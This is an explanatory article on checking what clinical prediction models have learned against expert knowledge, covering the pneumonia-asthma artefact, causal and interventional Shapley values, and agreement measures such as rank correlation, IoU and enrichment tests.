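# Comparing What a Predictive Model Has Learned with Expert Knowledge, and Telling Data Artefacts from New Findings

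## What is being compared, and what can a mismatch mean?

A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown outcome, such as whether a patient will die, from inputs such as age, diagnoses and test results. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the model's rules by fitting them to past cases. Researchers therefore often inspect a finished model to see which inputs drive its output, and compare the result with what specialists believe. Where the two disagree, the model may be wrong, the records used to train it may be misleading, or the specialists may be missing something.

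The best-known disagreement of this kind comes from a mid-1990s research project that tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine their inputs through many simple units and are hard to read. A less accurate model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported the same pattern in a modern but readable model trained on records of 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died.

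The rule described the records correctly, though it looked absurd because doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues, the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The reversal can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that without intensive care, 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of those without asthma. All the patients with asthma, and no others, go to intensive care, which cuts their risk of death by 60%. The hospital's records then show that 6% of patients with asthma died, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained on those records will treat asthma as protective, and it will predict new patients' deaths accurately as long as the hospital keeps treating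 patients the same way. If the hospital starts using the model to decide which patients to send home, those with asthma will go home first, and their risk will return to 15%.

The project did not deploy its neural networks because they had almost certainly learned the same asthma pattern as the rules, and nobody could see what else they had learned. This worry was justified, since in the 2015 model chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons.

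### The two sides of the comparison

The model's side of the comparison is an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to the model's output. These scores are easy to obtain from the 2015 pneumonia model because it is a sum. Each input adds to or subtracts from a running total *s*, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the total into a probability. The starting total is about −2.2, a risk of 10%. For a patient aged 86 with a fever above 41.5°C, age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1, so the total rises to −0.85 and the risk to 30%. If asthma subtracts 0.25 (an invented figure), the risk drops to 25%. The patient's attributions are +0.35 for age, +1 for fever and −0.25 for asthma.

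Most models are not simple sums, so their attributions need a further procedure. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) states the usual intuition that an input matters little if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. Importance can be measured in several ways. Even for their readable model, Caruana and colleagues could rank the inputs by how much accuracy fell when they removed one, by how well each input predicted on its own, or by the largest contribution it made for any patient. They found that no single ranking was the correct one.

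A learned pathway is the route by which an input changes a model's output, either directly or through intermediate features. An attribution summarises these pathways. A learned pathway is causal inside the model but not necessarily in the world. In the pneumonia model, for example, changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk of death, although having asthma does not itself help patients survive pneumonia.

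The human side of the comparison is the domain consensus, meaning what specialists in a field currently accept, as recorded in guidelines, databases, the literature or expert surveys. Researchers often rely on the literature. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), for instance, describes a neural network that predicts when a patient's asthma will worsen. Heavy use of reliever inhalers, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and obesity all raised its predictions, and the paper cites earlier studies that agree on each factor. Other researchers ask experts directly. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used a model to split intensive-care patients into 126 overlapping subgroups, then asked 15 clinicians how risky each subgroup was compared with the whole patient population.

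An explanation's faithfulness is easily confused with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model relies on; *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) uses the term "descriptive accuracy" for much the same thing. Plausibility is how well the explanation fits what a human expert expects. Suppose one explanation of the 1990s neural network lists age, fever and blood pressure but omits asthma. A doctor would find it plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the network did use asthma. In that case, a second explanation that shows asthma lowering the risk would be faithful, though it would look wrong to the doctor. The doctor cannot tell which one describes the network just by reading them, because that takes experiments on the network itself. Checking attributions against the consensus therefore tests their plausibility, and the result is informative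 about the model only to the extent that the attributions are faithful.

### Four explanations of a mismatch

When the attributions and the consensus disagree, there are four broad explanations.

- A comparison error is a mismatch that arises because the attribution misreports the model or because someone recorded the expert knowledge wrongly. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, surveyed 25 clinicians about when children can come off a ventilator, and suspected afterwards that a survey item about hours already spent on the machine had misled them.
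- A model flaw is a learned pattern that the data do not support, such as a chance fit in a small subgroup. In the 2015 pneumonia model the risk of death drops after the age of 100, where there were hardly any patients to learn from.
- A data artefact is a pattern that is present in the data but came about through the way people were treated, measured, recorded or selected. The intensive-care database that Gennatas and colleagues used gave the lowest possible coma score to patients on ventilators, whose responsiveness nobody could assess, so that a very low score looked less dangerous than it is.
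- A real finding is a pattern that holds in the world beyond the dataset and is missing from the consensus. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, give the example of an algorithm that found new signs of breast cancer prognosis in the stromal cells, the supporting tissue, rather than in the cancer cells.

A model that uses an artefact instead of the intended signal has learned a shortcut, as when a skin-cancer classifier responds to a ruler in the photograph.

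The explanations can overlap in a single case. The survey item that may have confused the clinicians described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The clinicians rated their chances of coming off it within the next 12 hours among the best of all 46 subgroups, but none of these children in the training data had done so. The success rate for this subgroup was higher in later patients from the same unit (20%) and in a second hospital's unit (40%), so the clinicians' rating may not be the plain mistake that the training data suggest. Digitale and colleagues attribute the variation to differences between the populations. Whatever the cause, the model's figure of zero was no more reliable than the clinicians' high rating.

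### How settled is the asthma case?

The asthma pattern is the usual example of a data artefact, and it probably is one, but the evidence for the intensive-care story is thinner than most retellings suggest. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalled that the project's doctors thought the rule over and said it was "probably" a true pattern. They reasoned that patients with asthma were probably admitted at once, possibly to intensive care, and probably also sought help sooner because they watch their breathing. This was informed judgement, and nobody seems to have checked it against the patients' admission records.

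Later data from other hospitals do not fit the explanation well. Storms, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Rates and risk factors associated with hospitalization for pneumonia with ICU admission*, examined 119,537 pneumonia admissions in six American health systems. Among patients under 75, those with asthma had 12 to 19% lower odds of going to intensive care, after adjustment for other illnesses. Zein and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, compared about 23,000 American inpatients with asthma to 204,000 without. All of them had pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. The patients with asthma had less than half the odds of dying in hospital, and they too went to intensive care less often. The difference in deaths also appears among patients already in intensive care. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically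 ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of patients without asthma.

The doctors could still be right, since hospitals in the 1990s may have handled asthma differently, but other explanations are also possible. People with asthma may reach hospital less ill. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, found that the 139 patients with asthma among 4,079 with pneumonia were nine years younger on average and had milder pneumonia on arrival, though their mortality was about the same as everyone else's. The pattern would then still be an artefact, but of selection rather than treatment. Zein and Erzurum suggest instead that the overactive immune defences of people with asthma clear infections faster, in which case part of the pattern would be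 a real finding.

Some of the asthma mismatch may even be comparison error. The consensus that asthma is dangerous rests partly on studies of who gets pneumonia. In *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids*, which covered some 7,300 adults, 22% of those who went to hospital with pneumonia had asthma, against 8% of the rest. That is good evidence that asthma raises the risk of going to hospital with pneumonia. The model instead estimated the risk of dying among people who already had pneumonia.

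### Agreement can mislead too

A match between model and experts deserves the same suspicion. In the intensive-care study, the model's most important input for predicting death was the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe, a measure of how well the lungs work. The ratio also came first in the clinicians' judgements, so the two rankings agree on the top input.

Gennatas and colleagues found that the two sides had different reasons. The clinicians treated the ratio as a measure of lung health, while the model used it as a sign of whether a patient was on a ventilator, which the dataset did not otherwise record. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and each gap had been filled with the average value. Nearly all the patients with a missing value were breathing without a ventilator, while about 60% of those with a measured value were on one, so the recorded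 number indicated who was likely to be on a ventilator. Among patients with a high ratio, which should mean healthy lungs, 13% of those on ventilators died, compared with under 5% of the others. The problem came to light through a disagreement elsewhere, when the clinicians rated certain subgroups with a high ratio as safer than the records showed.

### Why the explanation matters

Each explanation calls for a different response. If the mismatch comes from a comparison error, the model can stay as it is, and the researchers should recompute the attribution or reword the question to the experts. If they suspect a flaw in the model, they need more data or a fresh sample. For example, the pneumonia model shows a jump in risk at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues propose retraining it on other samples of patients to see whether the jump persists.

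The right response to a data artefact depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for pneumonia patients should keep the asthma pattern, because patients with asthma do survive more often under the care they get. A hospital deciding whom to send home must not use it. Deleting the asthma column from the data doesn't help, since other inputs correlated with asthma can carry the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues proposed editing the model instead, by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

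Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that such a patch does not correct the underlying fault. The model estimated how likely a patient is to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive at home. The researchers who built the original model in 1997 had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, and for asthma the assumption failed. The invented numbers from earlier illustrate the problem. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the estimate for a patient with asthma from 6% to roughly 10%, still well short of 15%. Redrawing the term could raise it to 15%, but that figure would have to come from another source, because the records contain no patients with asthma who went without intensive care.

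A real finding needs testing on new patients, and if it holds up, the expert consensus should change. Editing the finding out of the model would make the model worse. In the intensive-care study, for instance, clinicians overestimated the risk of death for patients of around 80 whose other measurements were good. This could be a real gap in the clinicians' knowledge, or it could be an artefact, if intensive care units turn away the frailest of the very old and admit mainly the robust ones.

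## Does an attribution show a cause in the world or only in the model?

The Shapley value is one of the most popular attribution methods for models that are not simple sums. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game fairly among cooperating players. In a predictive model, the inputs are the players, and the proceeds are the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction.

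A Shapley value can show what drives a model's output. Without further assumptions, it does not show what would happen to a patient if somebody changed the input. One common way of computing Shapley values can also give nonzero values to inputs that the model never uses.

### The formula and a worked example

For a model with n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

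Here S is a set of inputs whose values are already known, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the expected output when only those values are known. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when input i also becomes known. That change depends on which inputs were already known, so the formula takes a weighted sum over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction in the first bracket is the weight. It is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order. The scores of all the inputs add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

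The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S). Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the researcher has to fill the gaps, usually in one of two ways. The interventional method draws the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the known values. The conditional method draws them only from people who share the known values.

The choice matters when inputs are correlated. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, that each follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. The model's output is simply x1, so x2 plays no part in it. For a person with x1 = x2 = 1, the expected outputs are:

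| Known inputs | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when x2 alone is known. The interventional method then draws x1 from everyone, for whom x1 averages 0, while the conditional method draws it from people with x2 = 1, for whom it averages 0.8.

With two inputs, both weights are ½. The interventional scores are:

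- x1: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1
- x2: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

The conditional scores are:

- x1: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.6
- x2: ½ × (0.8 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.4

Suppose the output is a person's risk of lung cancer, x1 is how much they smoke and x2 is how yellow their fingers are. The conditional scores attribute 40% of this person's extra risk to stained fingers, so an expert who reads them may well call the model flawed. But the model does not use the stains at all, so the mismatch is a comparison error.

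If the model instead relies on the stains and ignores smoking, the interventional scores are 1 for the stains and 0 for smoking. The expert again sees a wrong pathway, but this time the model does use it. The conditional scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would make this model look more sensible than it is.

### Describing the model or describing the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional method is the right one. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the program. Smoking and stained fingers go together in the world, but a user can change the number for one without changing the number for the other. The entered numbers cause the program's output, however the real characteristics affect one another. To find the effect of one number, a researcher should therefore set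 it and let the others vary as they normally do.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They first show that the problem with conditional scores arises in real data. They trained a linear model on a national health survey of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional scores gave importance to body mass index (BMI), which was not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues note that this can be useful, for example when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its builders left out.

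They support interventional scores with an example from a lending model. They ranked each loan applicant's inputs by each type of score, then reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is the input's coefficient times its distance from the average, and resetting the input removes exactly that amount from the prediction. Still, a rejected applicant would want to know which inputs would lower the predicted risk most if changed.

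Chen and colleagues use a search for genes to show where conditional scores help. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. When the lasso drops one of the 40 but keeps a gene correlated with it, conditional scoring gives some of the credit to the dropped gene. It also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect on the response, so the ranking can suggest genes to test in experiments but can't show which ones are causes. The researchers got similar results by applying interventional scores to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight across correlated genes. That took seconds,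 whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

Interventional scores can also mislead, because they fill gaps with values from the whole population and so can produce people who could not exist, such as someone with a toddler's height and an adult's weight. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) consider this acceptable when auditing a model, but recommend conditional methods, which stay close to realistic cases, for learning about the world.

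Even then, researchers learn only about an association. Freiesleben and colleagues use records from Portuguese schools, in which each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics. A model can describe that relationship well without showing whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise a pupil's mathematics grade.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether an association reflects an effect depends on how other variables are related to the input and the outcome. A confounder influences both, so the two can be associated even if neither causes the other. A mediator is affected by the input and in turn affects the outcome, so it carries some of the input's effect. If the doctors' explanation of the asthma case is right, intensive care was a mediator between asthma and survival. A collider is a common effect of two other variables.

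A model with many inputs estimates what each one adds when the others stay fixed. Fixing a confounder removes a misleading link, but fixing a mediator removes part of a real effect, and fixing a collider can create a link between unrelated variables.

One variable can play several of these parts in the same model. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, imagine a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over ten years. Older people and smokers are more likely to become infected and also more likely to have a stroke, so the researchers include both variables:

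log-odds of stroke = β0 + β1 × HIV + β2 × smoking + β3 × age

Smoking and age confound the effect of HIV, so with both in the model, β1 estimates the total effect of infection. But HIV also mediates the effect of smoking, so β2 covers only the part of smoking's effect that does not pass through HIV. Age influences both smoking and HIV, so β3 leaves out any effect of age that passes through either.

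The problem gets worse if a hidden factor, such as poverty, affects both smoking and stroke. The estimate for HIV remains sound, because holding smoking fixed blocks the only route from poverty to HIV. But the estimate for smoking now includes some of the effect of poverty. The estimate for age is also wrong, even though poverty has no direct connection with age, because both affect smoking, which makes smoking a collider. Once the model holds smoking fixed, age is associated with poverty. For example, if older people smoke more, a young person who smokes as much as an old one is more likely to be poor.

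Medical papers often describe the participants in Table 1 and list all the coefficients of a model like this one in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland used the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every row of that second table as the same kind of effect. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, a study of nearly three million Californian births, describes the practice as still common. Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021), in *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, raised the fallacy as a concern about a study of risk factors for death from COVID-19.

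The remedy is to build a separate model for each effect of interest. *Reflection on modern methods* explains that a different exposure generally needs a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, calls the coefficients of adjustment variables "not worth reporting".

A predictive model with 30 inputs is in effect a Table 2 with 30 rows. Interventional Shapley values have the same problem. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that they capture only direct effects, whereas textbooks often state total effects. Salt raises the risk of stroke largely by raising blood pressure, so a model that includes blood pressure may give salt a score near zero without contradicting the textbook.

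### When a correct model has the sign "wrong"

The sign of an effect can even reverse. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test against their doctor's instructions. Blood glucose follows a simple rule:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast has no influence on who has the disease. Suppose two patients both have a glucose reading of 135. The first ate 30 grams of carbohydrate, which would bring a healthy person to about 97, so the probability of diabetes is over 99%. The second ate 90 grams, which would bring a healthy person to 121. The remaining 14 points could easily be noise, so the probability of diabetes is about 2%.

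Glucose is a collider of breakfast and diabetes, meaning that both affect it, and the model uses breakfast to interpret the glucose reading. An accurate model must therefore lower its prediction of diabetes as carbohydrates rise, so the Shapley values for carbohydrates are negative. This makes it look as though a large breakfast protects against diabetes, but the values reflect how the model interprets glucose.

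A second simulation by Martin and Haufe is easier to misread. The inputs are blood glucose, average blood sugar and BMI, and a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, as it does in reality. Yet the Shapley values for a high BMI are negative. BMI and diabetes both raise the two sugar measurements, so at a given sugar level, a high BMI offers an explanation other than diabetes and lowers the predicted risk. A doctor would probably report that the model had learned the effect of obesity backwards, but reversing the sign would make the predictions worse. The mismatch is a comparison error, because the doctor's knowledge concerns the total effect of BMI, while the score concerns BMI among people with the same blood sugar.

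### When a causal reading is defensible

A causal reading is sometimes justified. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) examine the partial dependence plot, a common way to display what a model has learned. To draw one, a researcher sets one input to the same value for every person in the data, leaves the other inputs as they were, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Each average is the interventional v from the formula above with one input known. Zhao and Hastie noticed that this calculation is identical to the back-door adjustment, Judea Pearl's formula for estimating causal effects from observational data.

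The plot therefore shows a real effect if the model predicts well and the other inputs meet Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion requires that none of the other inputs is an effect of the input under study, and that together they block every back-door path, which roughly means accounting for all the common causes of the input and the outcome. In the stroke model without the hidden factor, the other inputs meet the criterion for HIV but not for smoking, because HIV infection is partly an effect of smoking. In the diabetes model, they fail it for BMI because BMI raises blood sugar, which is another input.

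The outcome also must not cause the input, which rules out many diagnostic models. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses a pupil's grade to estimate how many hours the pupil studied. The estimate may be good, but raising the grade will not change the hours studied.

The data alone cannot show that the criterion holds, so someone has to draw a causal diagram and defend it. Zhao and Hastie try this with house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They think it reasonable to assume that pollution does not cause the other inputs, such as the number of rooms or the distance to the city centre. It is a bigger assumption that those inputs cover every common cause of pollution and prices. In their plots, prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution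 or some unmeasured difference between the areas causes the drop.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept the back-door route to a causal reading and add two others. One applies when the inputs cause the outcome and are causally independent of one another, which is rare in medicine. The other is to train the model on both experimental and observational data, using methods that keep only relationships that still hold under the interventions. Otherwise, they recommend using an explicitly causal model.

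### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Another approach builds the causal diagram into the attribution. In the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, v(S) is the expected output after someone changes the inputs in S in the real world, which also changes any inputs they affect. An asymmetric version, based on an idea of Christopher Frye and colleagues, counts only orderings in which causes come before their effects, so it gives most of the credit to the earliest cause.

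For the model whose output is x1, again with x1 = x2 = 1, the formulas of Heskes and colleagues give the following scores:

| What links the two inputs | Causal scores (x1, x2) | Asymmetric causal scores (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| x2 causes x1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Each influences the other | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |

If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises x1 to 0.8 on average, and x2's score includes that indirect effect, whereas if x1 causes x2, changing x2 does not affect x1. The model and the distribution of the inputs are the same in all four rows, so the scores differ only because of what the researcher assumes.

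Heskes and colleagues applied the method to bicycle rentals in Washington, with the assumption that season affects the weather. A day in October and a day in December 2012 both had a temperature of about 13°C and similar predicted rentals. Interventional scores gave almost identical explanations for the two days, based on temperature. Causal scores also credited the season, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

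The method requires at least a partial causal order of the inputs. For inputs with no order between them, the user must also judge whether they influence each other or share a hidden cause. The asymmetric version is especially sensitive to mistakes in the order. Heskes and colleagues consider a network with two unrelated binary inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. When the output is 1, each input scores ¼. If the user declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and ½, although neither input affects the other.

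Causal Shapley values still explain the model's prediction rather than the outcome. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) contrasts them with do-Shapley values, which use the same kind of intervention but measure the change in the real outcome. In the breakfast example, Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still give carbohydrates a negative score, because the model uses them that way. Do-Shapley values correctly give both carbohydrates and glucose a score of zero, because neither causes diabetes. These scores are of little help to someone who wants to know which measurement is informative.

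Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, treats the input under study as an observation and the remaining inputs as interventions, which removes the false links that colliders create. Glucose keeps a positive score, carbohydrates get zero, and in the second simulation a high BMI again raises the risk. However, the scores no longer add up to the prediction, and the evidence is mostly simulated. In the one real dataset, on eight proteins, the new scores stayed closer than ordinary Shapley values to each protein's simple association with the target, which is encouraging, but nobody knows the correct scores for those data.

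All these methods need a causal diagram, and recent work differs on where to get one. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns it from the data with the PC algorithm, which infers possible arrows from the correlations that remain when other variables are held fixed. This can help when there are many variables, but in the two-input example it could not determine the arrow's direction, because all four rows of the table fit the data equally well.

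*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) assumes the causal diagram is known and aims to reduce the computation. Exact Shapley values require v(S) for every set of inputs, which means more than a billion sets for 30 inputs, so the method follows the model's gradients along causal paths. Its benchmark uses randomly generated diagrams and computes causal Shapley values with access to the true causal model. Such a test can show that a method calculates well from a correct diagram, but a hospital would first have to find that diagram.

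In practice the diagram often comes from experts, which makes it hard to use the scores to check what experts believe. If experts wrongly think x2 drives x1, and the researchers draw an arrow from x2 to x1, then x2 will get a causal score of 0.4 and the experts will take this as confirmation.

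## How is agreement with expert knowledge measured?

Researchers can score a model's attributions against expert knowledge only after someone has written that knowledge down. The form of that record largely determines which score they can use.

| Form of the expert knowledge | Usual score |
|---|---|
| Ratings or rankings by experts | Rank correlation |
| Regions marked on an image | Overlap |
| A list of known markers | Shared top items |
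| A pathway database | Enrichment test |
| Findings that suffice for a diagnosis | Abductive explanations |
| A causal diagram | Number of differing arrows |

All six scores measure plausibility, so a high value does not show that the attributions are faithful to the model.

### Rankings and lists

When experts rank the inputs, a common score is Spearman's rank correlation. For n inputs without ties it is

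ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of input i. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Suppose a pneumonia model ranks age first, then fever, blood pressure and asthma, while doctors put asthma first and keep the other three in the same order. The differences are 1, 1, 1 and 3, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. One misplaced input is enough to make a short ranking look worse than random.

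Kendall's τ is the number of input pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the pneumonia example, three pairs match and three do not, so τ = 0. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) uses 1 − τ, which runs from 0 to 2, to score disagreement between the top inputs of two models. The same formula works for a model and an expert.

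An input that appears in only one of the two top-K lists gets rank K + 1 in the other, which makes the score hard to interpret. Two top-five lists with no inputs in common score about 1.7 (using the version of τ that corrects for ties), close to the score for a complete reversal. The paper's highest value, 1.54 for a language model that had seen no examples, could therefore reflect little overlap between the lists rather than opposite rankings.

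A simpler measure ignores order. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, use the fraction of inputs that two top-n lists share:

agreement = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / n

They followed a clinical collaborator's advice to leave out a score that requires inputs to hold the same position in both lists. Vital signs depend on one another, so their exact order at the top varies for reasons of little medical interest. The shared fraction still has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random top-five lists share 25% of their items on average when drawn from 20 inputs, but only 0.5% when drawn from 1,000.

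Brankovic and colleagues also compared their models' explanations with recorded alert triggers, a better standard than opinion. Their models predicted whether a patient on an Australian hospital ward would trigger an alert within eight hours, and the hospital's system recorded which measurement set off each alert, such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation. They counted how often the top-ranked input matched the recorded trigger. In 37% of one model's correct predictions, the top-ranked input was administrative, such as the length of the hospital stay, and so could not match any trigger. The researchers calculated the match rate both with and without these cases. Leaving them out makes the model look better, because it removes the explanations that a doctor would find hardest to accept.

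Published literature can take the place of a panel of experts. *XAI-Refine* (2026) does this for a model that estimates a person's age from connections in the brain. The researchers train the model five times and keep the connections that rank in the top 30% in at least four of the runs. The score is then

claim support rate = (kept connections with at least one supporting publication) / (all kept connections)

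Requiring a connection to rank among the top in four out of five training runs removes those that rank there by chance. But one publication is enough to count a connection as supported, so the score favours much-studied connections. It also does not penalise the model for missing well-established ones. The score would be more informative if it were compared with the support rate for all connections, including those the model ignores. If 60% of all connections have a supporting publication, a rate of 60% among the top ones is no better than picking connections at random.

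### Regions on an image

For images, experts outline the area that shows a disease. Researchers turn the model's attributions into a heat map and keep the hottest part as a second area. If A is the model's area and B the expert's, the two usual scores are

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the model marks 200 pixels, the doctor marks 100 and they share 80, IoU is 80/220 = 0.36 and Dice is 160/300 = 0.53. Dice is higher than IoU unless the overlap is perfect or absent, so values from different papers can be compared only if the papers use the same score. A more lenient measure is the hit rate, the share of images in which the hottest point lies inside the expert's outline.

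*MedicalPatchNet* uses IoU and hit rate to evaluate a chest X-ray classifier on CheXlocalize, a public set of X-rays with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined the same X-rays independently, which provides a human benchmark. The best of seven heat-map methods had an average IoU 24% below that of the three radiologists, and a hit rate 29% below. The gap in IoU was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the heat maps matched the reference better than the three radiologists did.

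The radiologists' average IoU with each other was highest for an enlarged heart, at only 0.72. Radiologists agree more when there is less to interpret. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, the boxes they drew around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of about 0.92. An IoU of 0.6 between model and expert could therefore be close to the level of agreement between experts for one disease and poor for another.

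A low overlap also has more than one possible cause, and the score can't be used to tell them apart. The CheXlocalize classifier was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, with an AUC (the probability that it scores a random X-ray with a device above a random one without) of 0.97. Yet its heat maps for devices had an IoU of only 0.16. The classifier may have used a shortcut elsewhere in the image, or the heat map may have been too coarse to show a thin tube, since the method computes a 14 by 14 grid and stretches it over an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

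Choices made before scoring also affect the measured agreement. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares a heart model's attributions with experts' markings on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through several channels called leads. The researchers scored only the leads that the expert had marked, so that empty leads would not distort the result. This means that a model's score would not drop if it relied mainly on an unmarked lead.

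### Pathways, sufficient findings and causal diagrams

Geneticists often know which genes work together without knowing how important each one is. Databases record these groups as pathways, and an enrichment test asks whether a pathway turns up among the model's top genes more often than chance would give. If the model scores N genes, K of them belong to the pathway, and x of the top n are in it, the probability of finding at least that many by chance is

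P = Σₖ₌ₓ [ C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n) ]

where the sum runs from k = x upwards and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose there are 20,000 genes, 200 of them in an immune pathway, and six of the model's top 100 belong to it. Chance would put one there on average, and the probability of six or more is about 0.0005. That is convincing for a pathway chosen in advance. A researcher who tests 1,000 pathways of this size, however, has about a 40% chance of at least one such result from luck alone if they are independent. The formula also treats genes as independent draws, whereas genes in a pathway tend to be active together and so to enter the top list together. Further controls are needed before enrichment counts as evidence of learning. When a model reads DNA directly, geneticists can instead check whether it has recovered known motifs, the short sequences to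 which proteins bind.

Clinical guidelines often list the findings that are enough for a diagnosis, and such a list is difficult to compare with a ranking of findings by importance. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses abductive explanations to compare a model with guidelines. An abductive explanation is a set of findings that guarantees the model's prediction whatever the patient's other findings are. Removing any finding from the set would lose the guarantee.

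In an invented example, a model predicts a heart attack whenever a patient has at least two of three findings: chest pain, an abnormal electrocardiogram and raised troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. For a patient with all three, the prediction has three abductive explanations, one for each pair. Cardiologists in this example consider the abnormal electrocardiogram and raised troponin sufficient together. Under Sonna and Grastien's strict definition, the model agrees with the cardiologists only if every explanation contains both of those findings. The model fails because one explanation is chest pain and raised troponin, which leaves out the electrocardiogram. Their relaxed definition requires only one explanation to contain both findings, so the model passes.

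The strict test is very hard to pass for a model with many inputs, because such a model can usually reach the same prediction in many ways. On a breast cancer dataset, the best of three models passed it for about 14% of the relevant cases. On a heart disease dataset, the best model passed it for more than 94%.

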